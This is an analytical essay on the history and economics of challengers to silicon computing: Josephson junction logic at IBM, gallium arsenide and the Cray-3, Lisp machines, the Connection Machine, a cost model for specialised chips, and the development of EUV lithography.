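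In IBM's logic circuits, a supply current just below the critical current ran through a small loop of junctions. A nearby wire carried the input signal, and its magnetic field lowered the critical current below the supply current. A voltage then appeared, and current flowed to the next gate instead. The gate stayed on after the input ended, so the power supply had to reverse direction at the end of every clock cycle to reset it.

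Because of the low voltage, the circuits gave off very little heat. A typical gate carried 400 microamperes and gave off about 1.2 microwatts when on. The same current at the few volts used in silicon circuits of the time produces about a thousand times as much heat. Less heat allows tighter packing, which matters for speed because a signal travels at most 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. The gates themselves were also fast, each taking as little as 13 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) in IBM's test chains. Gallagher and colleagues compare this with silicon CMOS at the 90 nm node, which came about 25 years later.

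### IBM's programme, 1964 to 1983

IBM had tried to build superconducting computers once before. In 1956 it began work on the cryotron, a switch in which a magnetic field makes a superconductor resistive. Within a year about 100 people were on the project, but IBM could not make the chips reliably and gave up in 1965. Juri Matisoo, an IBM researcher, then used the project's idle equipment to make Josephson junctions. His one-man effort had become a programme of about 125 people costing $20 million a year by the early 1980s, according to an article the historian Cyrus Mody (2016) adapted from his book *The Long Arm of Moore's Law*. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which wanted faster machines for breaking Soviet codes, paid about a quarter of the cost. The total came to roughly $250 million at 2016 prices.

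Manufacturing was difficult at first. IBM made its early junctions from lead alloys, which are soft, and repeated cooling and warming damaged them. Niobium is much tougher, but niobium oxide gave the junctions too much capacitance, which slows switching. IBM solved this by forming very small junctions on the edge of a niobium film. It set up a development line at its East Fishkill plant, and by mid-1983 critical currents varied by only 10 to 15 percent across suitable test chips. Critics had long argued that nobody could control the junctions' thin insulating layers well enough to build computer chips. Gallagher and colleagues conclude that fabrication was not ultimately what limited the technology.

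In the early 1980s the group also built a small system to test one critical signal path through a planned computer, across three chips and their connections. It ran with a cycle of 3.7 nanoseconds, or about 270 megahertz, close to the target of 300. But the cache, the processor's fast memory, was not ready, so the engineers used a wire with a one-nanosecond delay in its place.

IBM never produced a dependable cache. Its memory cells stored a bit as a current circulating in a superconducting loop, and the magnetic flux through the loop comes only in whole multiples of a fixed amount. Flux equals current times inductance, so if a smaller circuit carries less current, the loop needs more inductance and takes up more of the chip. The cells also tolerated very little variation. Physics Today reported in 1978 that IBM's Zurich laboratory had made a memory with almost 4,500 junctions, but IBM still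 could not build a 4-kilobit cache with an access time of about a nanosecond.

Josephson logic gates also sometimes failed to reset if the power supply reversed too quickly, an error called punchthrough. Reversing it more slowly made this rarer but never impossible, and a cycle much shorter than a nanosecond looked impractical. Heat also knocked junctions out of their resting state at random. To keep such errors rare, critical currents had to stay above about 100 microamperes, however small the device. The voltage was fixed too, so fitting twice as many junctions into the same area doubled the heat, whereas silicon's heat per unit of area stayed the same under Dennard scaling.

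In 1980 IBM asked the physicist Emerson Pugh to lead a comparison of Josephson chips with silicon, which then meant bipolar logic, whose transistors were faster than CMOS but drew current continuously. According to Mody, Pugh's committee estimated that Josephson chips might someday be three to six times as fast for the same power. A senior silicon specialist replied that the advantage was at most threefold and too small to justify the programme. Later that year, 12 of the 15 members of a task force voted to cancel it. One of the other three, Joseph Logue, thought the project had been managed too badly to be a fair test of the technology, and he took charge of it for two years. A second comparison in 1983 was less favourable to Josephson chips, and IBM ended the programme that September.

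### The moving target

Pugh's committee had to compare Josephson chips with the silicon of the next 15 years. If a rival device is expected to be *g* times as fast as today's silicon and takes *t* years to develop, and silicon improves by a fraction *r* each year, the rival's advantage at launch is *g* / (1 + *r*)^*t*. The table applies this formula to a rival with an expected tenfold gain after ten years, and to one that arrives three years late. The first two rates are the ones Thompson and Spanuth found for single-processor performance before and after 2005, and the third is a slower hypothetical rate.

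| Silicon's yearly gain | Silicon after 10 years | Rival's speed relative to silicon after 10 years | The same, if three years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 66 times as fast | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 22% | 7.3 times as fast | 1.4 | 0.75 |
| 8% | 2.2 times as fast | 4.6 | 3.7 |

If silicon improves at the fastest rate, a device that would have been revolutionary at the start of its development is about seven times slower than silicon by the time it reaches the market. At the middle rate, the device is slightly faster than silicon at launch, but a three-year delay makes it slower. A rival device can keep its lead through delays only when silicon improves slowly.

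Gallagher and colleagues recall that by 1983 the expected advantage of IBM's computer at launch was about threefold, even if someone solved the memory problem. If silicon improves by 52 percent a year, it closes a threefold gap in about two and a half years. At 22 percent it takes five and a half years, and at 8 percent it takes 14. A customer would have had to rewrite or adapt software and install a helium refrigerator for a lead that might last less than one generation of computers.

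The calculation assumes that the rival stops improving once it is on sale. A device that benefits as much as silicon from finer printing can keep its lead, because both improve together. Josephson circuits would have benefited less, because their heat per area rose and their memory shrank poorly. These physical limits made it harder to catch up with silicon as it improved, and a larger research budget could not have changed the size of the flux quantum, which is a physical constant.

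### Gallium arsenide logic and the Cray-3

Electrons move about six times as easily through gallium arsenide as through silicon, but this made working logic circuits at most about three times as fast as CMOS circuits with features of the same size.

Silicon's great advantage is that heating a wafer in oxygen grows a stable layer of insulating oxide, which chipmakers long used to separate a transistor's gate from the channel beneath it. Gallium arsenide has no comparable oxide, so designers put the metal gate directly on the semiconductor. Current leaks through such a gate if its voltage rises too far, so the voltages that represent 0 and 1 have to be close together.

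Gallium arsenide is also badly suited to the complementary transistor pairs that keep CMOS chips cool. One transistor in each pair conducts with electrons and the other with holes, the gaps left by missing electrons. Holes move slightly more slowly in gallium arsenide than in silicon, so only the electron transistor gets faster. Designers therefore usually relied on electrons alone and accepted circuits that draw current, and so produce heat, even when they are not switching. Gallium arsenide conducts heat only about a third as well as silicon, which makes this heat harder to remove.

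Gallium arsenide wafers were also smaller and more expensive. A wafer with half the diameter holds about a quarter as many chips but goes through similar manufacturing steps. More investment might have removed some of this disadvantage. ATP, a US government programme that helped fund industrial research, noted that years of refinement in design and manufacturing had gone into silicon instead.

Optimism was nonetheless high in the mid-1980s. The Los Angeles Times (1985) described start-ups such as GigaBit and Vitesse competing to make gallium arsenide logic for supercomputers, where it said silicon had reached its speed limit. Seymour Cray, the best-known designer of supercomputers, chose the material for his Cray-3. He wanted it to be twelve times as fast as the 1985 Cray-2, with a factor of three from gallium arsenide and a factor of four from more processors. His employer, Cray Research,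 decided to stop funding the project and spun it off as Cray Computer Corporation in 1989. That year, *Silicon’s Speedier Cousins* in Air & Space Forces Magazine gave mid-1991 as the date of the first delivery.

The only order for the Cray-3 came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lab Cancels Supercomputer in Blow to Cray*, the laboratory cancelled the $30 million contract after the company missed a deadline for intermediate tests in December 1991. It bought a C-90 from Cray Research instead, for a similar price. The C-90's silicon bipolar chips ran at roughly half the Cray-3's clock rate, but each processor could do twice as many calculations per cycle, which offset the Cray-3's faster transistors. With 16 processors, the two designs had about the same peak speed.

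A four-processor Cray-3 finally went on loan to the US National Center for Atmospheric Research in May 1993. NCAR's *Cray Computer Corporation* gives the machine's clock cycle as 2.08 nanoseconds, the shortest of any supercomputer then available, and its power consumption as 90 kilowatts. The clock was about twice as fast as the Cray-2's, but Cray had expected gallium arsenide to make it three times as fast. The main memory still used silicon chips. By 1996, Digital Equipment was selling a silicon CMOS microprocessor with a 500-megahertz clock, slightly faster than the Cray-3's.

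Cray Computer filed for bankruptcy in March 1995, after it failed to raise up to $25 million from investors. Its *Form 10-Q* (1995) lists $358 million in research and development spending since the project began in 1983, and no orders for its products when the report was filed. Making the chips was part of the burden. Gallium arsenide was an unproven technology, and Cray had to invest in the company that produced the chips, according to the Computer History Museum's *Cray-3 CPU section*. Defence spending had also fallen after the Cold War. An industry report, *Cash-Starved Cray Computer Closes, Seeks Chapter 11* (1995), says that this decline and cheap microprocessors hurt the company, but that supercomputing as a whole was thriving. Buyers were moving to machines that combined many ordinary processors.

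### Where gallium arsenide succeeded

Gallium arsenide did well outside digital logic. DARPA, the US military research agency, began funding it in the mid-1970s, and DARPA's *Gallium Arsenide* credits the work with helping to shrink GPS receivers in the 1980s. A history by Defense Media Network says the agency valued the material for radar and communications, although it would not displace silicon in dense digital circuits. Mobile phones later used gallium arsenide amplifiers to strengthen their radio signals. These amplifiers need few transistors, so density and the lack of complementary pairs matter little, and gallium arsenide's faster electrons justify its higher price.

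Gallium arsenide suits lasers because an electron that drops to a lower energy level in it can readily release the difference as light, whereas in silicon most of the energy becomes heat. Silicon could not be used to make these lasers, so sixty years of investment in it gave it no advantage.

### Physics or economics?

Critics of lock-in theory say a promising technology needs an owner able to carry early losses, and IBM's Josephson programme had one. IBM still cancelled it, and Gallagher and colleagues put silicon's progress, which was funded by its own sales, first among the reasons. The veterans Mody interviewed all came to accept the decision, but they disagreed about whether the main cause was memory, punchthrough or competition from silicon.

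Japanese researchers continued after 1983, and their results help to separate these explanations. In 1988 Fujitsu demonstrated a 4-kilobit memory and a 4-bit Josephson processor running at 1.1 gigahertz. Japan's Electrotechnical Laboratory later built a complete small computer with 26,000 junctions on four chips, according to Tech Monitor. A few more years of work had therefore solved part of the memory problem, but by then IBM had a 5-kilobit silicon cache that worked at room temperature with an access time below a nanosecond. Slower progress in silicon might have given Josephson machines several years in code-breaking and scientific computing. It would not have made their memory shrink well or stopped heat from building up in denser logic, so wider use seems unlikely.

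Silicon bipolar logic had a similar problem with heat, and about a decade later CMOS replaced it in high-performance computers. So computer makers abandoned an established device when they had a good replacement. But CMOS had already reached high volume in cheaper products, and supercomputer sales did not have to fund its development.

The material's physics explains more of the failure in the case of gallium arsenide logic. More money could have produced larger wafers and better yields, but holes would still have moved slowly. If silicon had improved more slowly, the Cray-3 might have stayed competitive with microprocessors for longer. It would still have lost the Livermore order, because the C-90 already existed and matched it without faster transistors. The later stall in silicon clock speeds does little to strengthen the case for gallium arsenide, because heat caused the stall and the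 gallium arsenide logic of the 1990s ran hotter than CMOS.

### Superconducting logic in 2025 and 2026

Superconducting logic should look more attractive now that silicon improves more slowly, if silicon's pace was the main obstacle. Interest has revived, and some of the old difficulties have eased. Newer circuits represent bits as brief magnetic pulses and reset themselves, which avoids punchthrough. Developers can also use much of the equipment built for silicon. Snowcap Compute, a start-up that raised $23 million in June 2025, says existing fabs can make its chips on standard 300-millimetre wafers (SiliconANGLE, 2025). That would spare it much of the fixed cost that makes a new device hard to launch. The company planned its first basic chip for the end of 2026, with full systems later (The Star, *Snowcap Compute raises $23 million for superconducting AI chips*, 2025).

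Other projects are also at an early stage. In December 2026 another start-up, Great Sky, and the research centre imec agreed to develop proof-of-concept AI chips that combine superconducting circuits with CMOS (Photonics Online, *Great Sky Partners With imec To Develop Next-Generation Superconducting AI Chips*). The American foundry SkyWater has launched a superconducting process, with a quantum-computing firm as a lead customer (Evertiq, *SkyWater partners with Qolab to advance superconducting technology*, 2026). Quantum computers built from superconducting circuits already need refrigeration, so the need for cooling adds no new cost.

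Cooling reduces the energy advantage of superconducting devices. Even an ideal refrigerator needs about 70 watts of power to remove one watt of heat at 4 degrees above absolute zero, and real ones need several times more. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that switches with an estimated five times the least energy physics allows. Its claimed advantage over today's chips is a million-fold before cooling, but would fall to 2,000-fold if the refrigerator used 500 watts per watt removed. That is still enormous, but it applies to a single bit, without the wiring and control circuits of a full memory.

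Superconducting logic has still not produced a general-purpose commercial processor, twenty years after silicon's clock speeds levelled off. This suggests that memory and cooling have held it back at least as much as silicon's rapid improvement. The evidence is weak, however, because funding has been thin. Adjusted for inflation, Snowcap's $23 million would have paid for less than half a year of IBM's programme at its peak.

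## Lisp machines and the Connection Machine: when a specialised computer pays

Josephson and gallium arsenide computers needed a new kind of switch. Two other alternatives to conventional computers in the 1980s, Lisp machines and the Connection Machine, used ordinary silicon chips and differed only in their architecture. Both designs came from the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and found customers. By the mid-1990s, both had lost their markets to computers built around cheap general-purpose microprocessors.

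### Lisp machines

Many AI researchers in the 1970s wrote their programs in Lisp, a language designed for handling symbols and lists. In most languages, the programmer declares what kind of data each variable will hold, so the program can add two variables without checking their types. In Lisp, either variable might hold a whole number, a fraction or a piece of text. A conventional processor has to run extra instructions to check the types, which could make a simple addition take five times as long. Programmers could turn these checks off, but then a mistake might produce a wrong answer without any warning.

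In 1974 Richard Greenblatt, Jack Holloway and Tom Knight began designing a computer to support the next generation of AI research, as Knight recounts in his thesis, *Implementation of a List Processing Machine*. Symbolics, a company that grew out of the project, sold later versions. Moon (1987), one of its designers, explains in *Symbolics Architecture* how the 3600 series checked data types without slowing down. Each word of memory had four bits more than a 32-bit number needs, mainly to hold a tag recording the type of data. When the machine added two words, one circuit computed their sum as if they were whole numbers while another examined the tags. If either word was not a whole number, the machine discarded the sum and did the right kind of addition. The checks took no extra time, and the tags added about 10 percent to the memory.

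MIT's laboratory built about 25 early Lisp machines that sold for around $50,000 each, and Symbolics made about 100 of its first model at $70,000 each. By 1988 all manufacturers together, including Xerox and Texas Instruments, had made perhaps 7,000.

The gain in speed was modest. Moon compared a Symbolics machine with two conventional ones, adjusting the figures so that all three had about the same cycle time. On a Lisp test, the Symbolics was 2.1 times as fast as Motorola's 68020 microprocessor. It was 1.75 to 3.9 times as fast as Digital Equipment's VAX 11/780, depending on which version of Lisp the VAX ran. The conventional machines had their safety checks turned off, which made them faster. But Moon had also scaled the 68020's results down from 16 megahertz to 10, and at the 68020's actual speed the Symbolics would have been only about 1.3 times as fast. On a Fortran test of ordinary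 arithmetic, the VAX was 1.8 times as fast as the Symbolics.

Moon expected conventional hardware to stay "a couple of years ahead" in speed and price because it had a larger market. Ordinary processors were then getting about 52 percent faster each year, so a two-year lead meant a 2.3-fold difference in speed, enough to cancel the Lisp architecture's 2.1-fold advantage. Moon hoped that better programming tools would keep Lisp machines attractive anyway, and pointed out that the processor usually made up less than a quarter of a system's cost.

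Symbolics and Texas Instruments later put their Lisp processors on single chips and sold them on boards that plugged into other companies' computers. This cut the cost but did not close the gap in sales. By the early 1990s, cheap desktop computers ran Lisp faster than Lisp machines did, and most of the manufacturers had closed or turned to software. Commercial interest in AI had also collapsed in the late 1980s, so the companies would have struggled even without competition from microprocessors. But customers who still wanted to run Lisp also switched to the cheaper machines.

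### The Connection Machine

Danny Hillis, a graduate student at MIT, wanted a computer that worked on many pieces of data at once, as a brain does. His Connection Machine had up to 65,536 simple processors, all carrying out the same instruction at the same time on different data. An image program could give every pixel its own processor, whereas an ordinary computer would process them in a loop. Each processor handled only one bit at a time, so adding two 32-bit numbers took at least 32 steps, but the machine could add 65,536 pairs in that time.

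Hillis and Sheryl Handler founded Thinking Machines in 1983 to build the Connection Machine. Taubes (1995), in *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines*, reports that the first model, the CM-1, cost $5 million and that the company sold seven, mostly with DARPA subsidies. Few AI laboratories could afford one, and almost nobody else wanted a machine that could not run Fortran, the standard language of scientific computing, and had no hardware for floating-point arithmetic (calculation with numbers that have a fractional part).

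The CM-2 corrected both faults by adding conventional floating-point processors. According to the head of the company's AI group, many of the first customers did most of their computing on these and ignored the 65,536 simple ones. These customers still had to learn new programming techniques. Sales nevertheless reached $45 million in 1989 and about $65 million in 1990. In 1991 the Wall Street Journal revealed that DARPA had subsidised the sale of about 24 machines, sometimes paying the full price. Taubes puts the subsidies at $55 million, about a fifth of the company's revenue up to then.

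By that time, competitors were building parallel computers from a smaller number of standard microprocessors. These were cheap because personal computers and workstations already used them in large numbers, and they could run existing software. Thinking Machines adopted the same approach for its CM-5 after 18 months of internal argument. The CM-5 was slower than the CM-2 when the company announced it in October 1991, partly because the standard chips it needed were not ready. The subsidies stopped, the company lost $17 million in 1992, and it filed for bankruptcy in August 1994.

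Taubes blames bad management, and plenty of evidence supports him, including a ten-year lease at more than four times the rent per square foot that a neighbouring software company paid. But other makers of parallel supercomputers failed around the same time, so management cannot be the whole explanation. In 1990 the computer designer Gordon Bell bet Hillis that the fastest scientific computer at the end of 1995 would have fewer than 100 processors. Hillis, the favourite at the time, bet on more than 1,000. By January 1996, when the magazine *Upside* reported on the bet, Bell was claiming victory and Hillis thought both had lost, because the market for such machines had almost disappeared. Software for thousands of processors had improved more slowly than microprocessors, and a few dozen microprocessors could now do the same jobs.

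Computers with thousands of processors later became standard in scientific computing, but their makers built them from chips that sold in large numbers for other purposes. Hillis was right that parallel computing would matter, but the custom processor did not last.

### A model of the choice

Thompson and Spanuth expressed this competition as a formula in their 2018 paper, and published a shorter version in *Communications of the ACM* in 2021. They consider a buyer who can spend a sum of money on either one specialised chip or a series of general-purpose chips, replacing each when it is no longer useful. The general-purpose chips start out slower but improve with each replacement. The specialised chip is the better purchase if it does more total work over the lifetime of the series.

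| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| P_s | Speed of the specialised chip, which stays the same | |
| P_g | Speed of the general-purpose chip at the start | |
| λ | Yearly gain in performance per dollar of general-purpose chips, from the official price index | 48% (2000–2004) or 8% (2008–2013) |
| r | The same gain as a continuous rate, ln(1 + λ) | 0.392 or 0.077 |
| m | Years a buyer keeps each general-purpose chip | 4 |
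| κ | Cost of making one chip of either kind | $50 |
| F | Fixed cost of developing the specialised chip | $30 million |
| N | Number of specialised chips made | |
| T | Years the series of general-purpose chips lasts | |

Over *T* years, the specialised chip does P_s · T units of work. The model treats the improvement of general-purpose chips as continuous, so after *t* years their speed is P_g · e^(rt). Adding this up from 0 to *T* gives a total of P_g · (e^(rT) − 1)/r. The specialised chip does at least as much work if

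P_s · T ≥ P_g · (e^(rT) − 1)/r,

and dividing both sides by P_g · T gives the condition

P_s/P_g ≥ (e^(rT) − 1)/(rT).

The right-hand side is the average speed of the general-purpose chips over the whole period, relative to their speed at the start, and the specialised chip has to exceed that average.

*T* depends on how much more the specialised chip costs. Each one costs κ to make plus an equal share of the development cost, F/N. Intel's accounts suggested that its fixed costs per chip were about the same as its manufacturing costs, so the model puts the cost of a general-purpose chip at 2κ, or $100. If both sellers add the same percentage for profit, the specialised chip costs (κ + F/N)/2κ times as much as a general-purpose one. Since each general-purpose chip lasts *m* years,

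T = m · (κ + F/N)/2κ = (m/2)(1 + F/(κN)).

For example, if a company makes 167,000 specialised chips, the development cost is about $180 per chip and the total cost is $230 per chip. The same money would buy 2.3 general-purpose chips, which would last 9.2 years if used one after another for four years each. At a yearly gain of 48 percent, *rT* is 3.6 and the required speed-up is about 10.

The table gives the paper's thresholds, with the relative cost and the period *T* that each implies.

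| Yearly gain of general-purpose chips | Speed-up from specialising | Chips needed | Cost relative to a general-purpose chip | T, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 2 times | 1,000,000 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 48% | 10 times | 167,000 | 2.3 | 9.2 |
| 48% | 100 times | 83,000 | 4.1 | 16.5 |
| 8% | 2 times | 81,000 | 4.2 | 16.8 |
| 8% | 10 times | 27,000 | 11.6 | 46 |
| 8% | 100 times | 15,000 | 20.5 | 82 |

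The relative costs apply to the 1980s, but the chip counts do not, because a Lisp processor then cost far more than $50 to make. With ordinary processors improving by 48 percent a year, a machine that is twice as fast pays only if its cost is below about 80 percent of an ordinary machine's. Moon describes Symbolics machines as more expensive than most workstations, so they were a poor buy on speed alone and made sense only for customers who valued the safety checks and programming tools.

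### Problems with the thresholds

Thompson and Spanuth conclude that once progress slowed to 8 percent a year, many more applications could justify their own chips. But their threshold of 27,000 chips for a tenfold speed-up depends on the buyer keeping the chip for about 46 years. New general-purpose chips would overtake it after 30 years, and hardly anyone keeps a processor for even half that long.

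A simple alternative is to assume that buyers replace both kinds of chip after four years. If the work can be divided among several general-purpose chips, as work that suits specialised hardware usually can, the specialised chip is worth buying when its speed-up exceeds its relative cost. On this assumption, the paper's thresholds for slow progress are too low for the smaller speed-ups. A tenfold speed-up needs about 32,000 chips instead of 27,000, and a twofold one needs 200,000 instead of 81,000. For a hundredfold speed-up the paper's threshold is too high, and about 3,000 chips are enough.

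In this version, the number of chips needed does not depend on how fast general-purpose chips improve. Much of the difference between the thresholds at 48 and 8 percent therefore comes from the assumption about how long buyers keep their chips. Slower progress still helps the maker of a specialised chip, because the design keeps its lead for longer. To sell 200,000 chips before losing a twofold lead, the maker would have to sell about 113,000 a year if general-purpose chips improve by 48 percent a year, but about 22,000 if they improve by 8 percent.

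The inputs are uncertain too. The 8 percent figure comes from a price index that probably understates the later gains. At 22 percent a year, the rate for single-processor performance after 2005, the paper's formula gives a threshold of about 74,000 chips for a tenfold speed-up and 278,000 for a twofold one. The paper also uses a replacement time of four years in both periods, although it quotes Intel's chief executive as saying in 2016 that the time had risen to five or six years. If the replacement time is six years and the annual gain stays at 8 percent, the threshold for a tenfold speed-up rises from 27,000 chips to about 41,000.

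The table assumes a fixed cost of $30 million, which was the cost of developing a chip on an older process. Thompson and Spanuth give about $80 million for the most advanced process of 2018. Because the number of chips needed is proportional to the fixed cost, the higher figure multiplies every threshold in the table by 2.7.

Speed-ups are also hard to measure fairly. Nvidia reported that various scientific and AI programs ran 5 to more than 35 times faster on its graphics processors. Researchers at Intel, which sold the competing general-purpose processors, objected that such comparisons often ran poorly optimised software on those processors. In their own tests, the graphics processor was only 2.5 times faster. Both companies had a commercial interest in the result, and few customers optimise their programs as thoroughly as Intel's researchers did, so a typical gain was probably between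 the two companies' figures.

### The cost of rewriting software

The thresholds leave out the cost of adapting programs to the new chip. Thompson and Spanuth estimate it at $11 a line, assuming a programmer writes five lines an hour. A program of 100,000 lines would add about $1 million to the fixed cost, which hardly changes the thresholds. Rewriting Microsoft Office, with about 45 million lines, would cost around $500 million. That would raise the threshold for a tenfold speed-up from 27,000 chips to about 470,000, if general-purpose chips improve by 8 percent a year.

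A new architecture therefore has the best chance where a small amount of code does most of the computing. Even then, some chips are so hard to program that customers give up. IBM, Sony and Toshiba developed the Cell processor, which went into the PlayStation 3 game console in 2006, but IBM ended development of the line three years later, partly for this reason. Customers who have adapted their software to a specialised chip will tend to stay with it even if general-purpose chips start improving quickly again, because going back would mean another expensive rewrite.

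### The fast lane and the slow lane

For decades, sales of general-purpose processors paid for better ones, which attracted more buyers. Thompson and Spanuth argue that this cycle has begun to reverse. As improvement slows, people replace their computers less often and some users switch to specialised chips. That leaves less money for improving general-purpose processors, so more users switch. Thompson and Spanuth expect computing to split into a "fast lane" of applications with their own rapidly improving chips and a "slow lane" of applications that remain on general-purpose ones.

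To get its own specialised chips, an application needs a large market and the right kind of calculation. Such chips do best when a program can do many calculations at once, follows a predictable pattern, rarely has to fetch data from memory, and can tolerate low precision. Databases have an enormous market but the wrong kind of calculation. If two people each try to withdraw $100 from an account holding $125, the computer must process one request before it can decide on the other. Climate modelling might benefit from its own chips, but there are too few climate modellers to pay for them. Other applications have many small users who cannot easily organise a joint order, although cloud companies can help by buying specialised chips and renting them out.

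Some evidence fits the thesis well. By 2018 general-purpose processors took up less than 20 percent of the area of an iPhone's main chip. That year, for the first time, specialised processors added more performance than general-purpose ones to the list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers.

The prediction that specialised chips would rely largely on older manufacturing processes, and so contribute little to the cost of new ones, has held up less well. Demand for AI chips now pays for much of TSMC's investment in its most advanced processes. General-purpose processors can be made with the same processes, so the two kinds of chip still share manufacturing technology. But designers of general-purpose processors have to compete with AI companies for wafers and pay higher prices, so general-purpose computing is still at a disadvantage.

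This matters for new devices because specialised chips made on the standard process add to silicon's volume and help pay for its next improvement. Thompson and Spanuth give another reason specialisation might delay a successor to silicon. When nearly everyone used the same kind of processor, a new device that could run existing programs could have competed for the whole market. If users have rewritten their software for many different chips, each group needs a separate reason to switch. But a device that does only one job well no longer has to match a general-purpose processor at everything else. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the new device could run ordinary programs.

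Slower progress in general-purpose chips does not reduce the fixed cost of a new device or process. In the paper's formula, when yearly improvement falls from 48 to 8 percent, the number of chips needed to justify a tenfold speed-up falls by a factor of six, to 27,000. Replacing the $30 million development cost with $10 billion for a fab multiplies that number by 333, to about 9 million. That is 54 times as many chips as a new architecture on the standard process needed when silicon was improving at 48 percent a year.

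## EUV lithography and 450 mm wafers: how the industry changes its own process

A change to the manufacturing process needs toolmakers, material suppliers and chipmakers to be ready at about the same time, whereas a new architecture needs only a design firm and a foundry willing to take its order. Since the 1990s the industry has attempted two very large process changes, both of which kept silicon CMOS. It moved its most demanding printing steps to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, more than thirty years after the first EUV experiments. It also spent years preparing to enlarge wafers from 300 to 450 millimetres across, but abandoned the plan.

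### Why chipmakers wanted a shorter wavelength

The machine that prints a mask's pattern is called a scanner, and the light-sensitive coating on the wafer is called photoresist. The finest set of parallel lines a scanner can print in one exposure follows from

half-pitch = k · λ / NA.

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The factor k depends on the mask, the lighting and the resist, and cannot fall below 0.25.

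In the 2000s, leading fabs printed with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, at a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Putting water between the lens and the wafer raised the numerical aperture from about 0.93 to 1.35, which lowered the resolution limit from 52 nanometres to 36. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so even with a numerical aperture of 0.33 the limit is about 10 nanometres.

DUV machines can print finer patterns if chipmakers split one layer into several exposures, each filling gaps left by the last. But every extra exposure adds a mask, more time and another chance of misalignment. ASML, the Dutch company that makes all EUV machines, estimated that a 7 nm chip needs nine lithography steps with EUV and 34 with DUV (quoted in VerWey, 2024, *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology).

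### Light from tin droplets

Every second, an EUV machine fires a laser at 50,000 droplets of tin, each about 30 micrometres across. The tin turns into a hot plasma that gives off EUV light. Air and glass both absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, spaced so that their weak reflections reinforce one another. A mirror still reflects only about 70 percent of the light, so after eleven reflections about 2 percent (0.7^11) is left.

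These losses made light-source power the hardest problem to solve. A weak source requires long exposures, and a scanner has to print more than a hundred wafers an hour to be worth its price.

The photoresist made the power problem worse. An EUV photon carries 14 times as much energy as a DUV one, so the same dose contains a fourteenth as many photons. A dose of 20 millijoules per square centimetre delivers about 1,400 EUV photons to a square 10 nanometres on a side, and that number varies at random by about 2.7 percent, compared with 0.7 percent for DUV. The resist absorbs only some of the photons, so the real variation is larger, and this variation leaves the edges of printed lines ragged. A more sensitive resist speeds up printing because it needs fewer photons, but having fewer photons makes the edges more ragged.

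Masks were difficult because an EUV mask is a layered mirror, and a bump a few nanometres high beneath the layers can spoil the same spot on every chip. Chipmakers protect DUV masks from dust with a transparent membrane called a pellicle, but hardly any material lets EUV light through. ASML had already begun shipping production machines when it reported a suitable membrane material (ASML, 2014).

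### From the first image to volume production

Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented the first EUV images in 1986. VerWey says the audience was reluctant to believe them. Bell Laboratories proposed similar work to the US government that year, and a reviewer replied that silicon circuits would never need features as small as 0.1 micrometres.

At least four other techniques competed with EUV to succeed DUV, including X-rays at IBM and electron beams at Nikon. In 1997, a task force of SEMATECH, the American chip industry's research consortium, ranked EUV fourth. EUV's advantage was that chipmakers could adopt it without changing the rest of the fab. According to *Nat Ceglio*, Chip History's profile of one of EUV's developers, each machine would fit into existing production lines because it would have its own light source and use masks as existing scanners did.

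The US Department of Energy paid for much of the early American EUV research at its national laboratories, then withdrew its funding in the mid-1990s. Intel had approved $200 million for its own EUV research in 1992, and in 1997 it formed a consortium, EUV LLC, whose members committed $250 million and covered all of the laboratories' EUV costs. ASML joined in 1999, over objections from some US officials. The government would not allow the consortium to license the technology to Japanese toolmakers, and the consortium's former head later blamed this for the lack of competition in EUV.

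The consortium solved many problems and built a prototype before closing in 2004. But the hard problems remained, and improvements to DUV had made EUV less urgent. In 2005 a conference speaker predicted that "no one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV". Canon dropped out by 2009 and Nikon in 2011. Early buyers had expected to pay $15–20 million per machine, but the one ASML shipped to Samsung in 2010 cost $120 million.

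| Target | Due | Achieved | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A successor to DUV in volume production (industry roadmap, mid-1990s) | 2005 | 2019 | 14 years |
| First trial machine delivered (EUV LLC) | 2004 | 2006 | 2 years |
| Machines ready for production (ASML, Nikon and Canon, mid-2000s) | 2009 | 2013, by ASML only | 4 years |
| 125 wafers an hour (ASML, January 2014) | 2015 | 2017 | 2 years |

The trial machines were only two years late, but Samsung and TSMC did not sell chips made with EUV until 13 years later. A working prototype was therefore a poor guide to when the technology would matter commercially.

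By 2012 ASML was the only company still developing EUV machines, and it was short of money, so it asked its three largest customers for help. Intel pledged €829 million for research and development (Intel, 2012), and contributions from TSMC and Samsung brought the total to €1.38 billion (ASML, 2012). The three also agreed to buy about €3.8 billion of ASML's shares. ASML then bought Cymer, the American company developing the light source, for $2.5 billion. The power of the light source remained a concern, and *Key decisions on EUV introduction delayed* (2013) reports that customers had postponed decisions on introducing EUV by six to nine months and were preparing a fallback.

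*Are there no more wavelengths?*, by the chip research firm TechInsights, describes ASML as a reluctant participant that others had to push into EUV, whereas popular accounts often credit the company's foresight. VerWey's history gives some support to the TechInsights account, since Intel pressed for ASML's inclusion and kept the research going when public money ran out.

### What decides the speed of substitution

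In *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (2016), Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor studied ten transitions between generations of lithography equipment from 1972 to 2009 to find out why some were quick and others took many years. Better performance alone could not account for the differences in speed, so they also examined how much else, such as masks and resists, had to change before each new tool was useful, and how far improvements to the old tool, or to the parts and materials around it, could still extend its life.

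| Other things the new tool needs | Room to improve the old tool | Expected course |
|---|---|---|
| Few | Little | Fast replacement |
| Few | Much | The new tool gains share gradually, and both stay in use |
| Many | Little | Little change until the missing parts arrive, then fast replacement |
| Many | Much | Slowest replacement |

The ten transitions fitted these predictions well, but ten is a small sample, and Adner and Kapoor classified the cases in hindsight, which makes a good fit easier to find.

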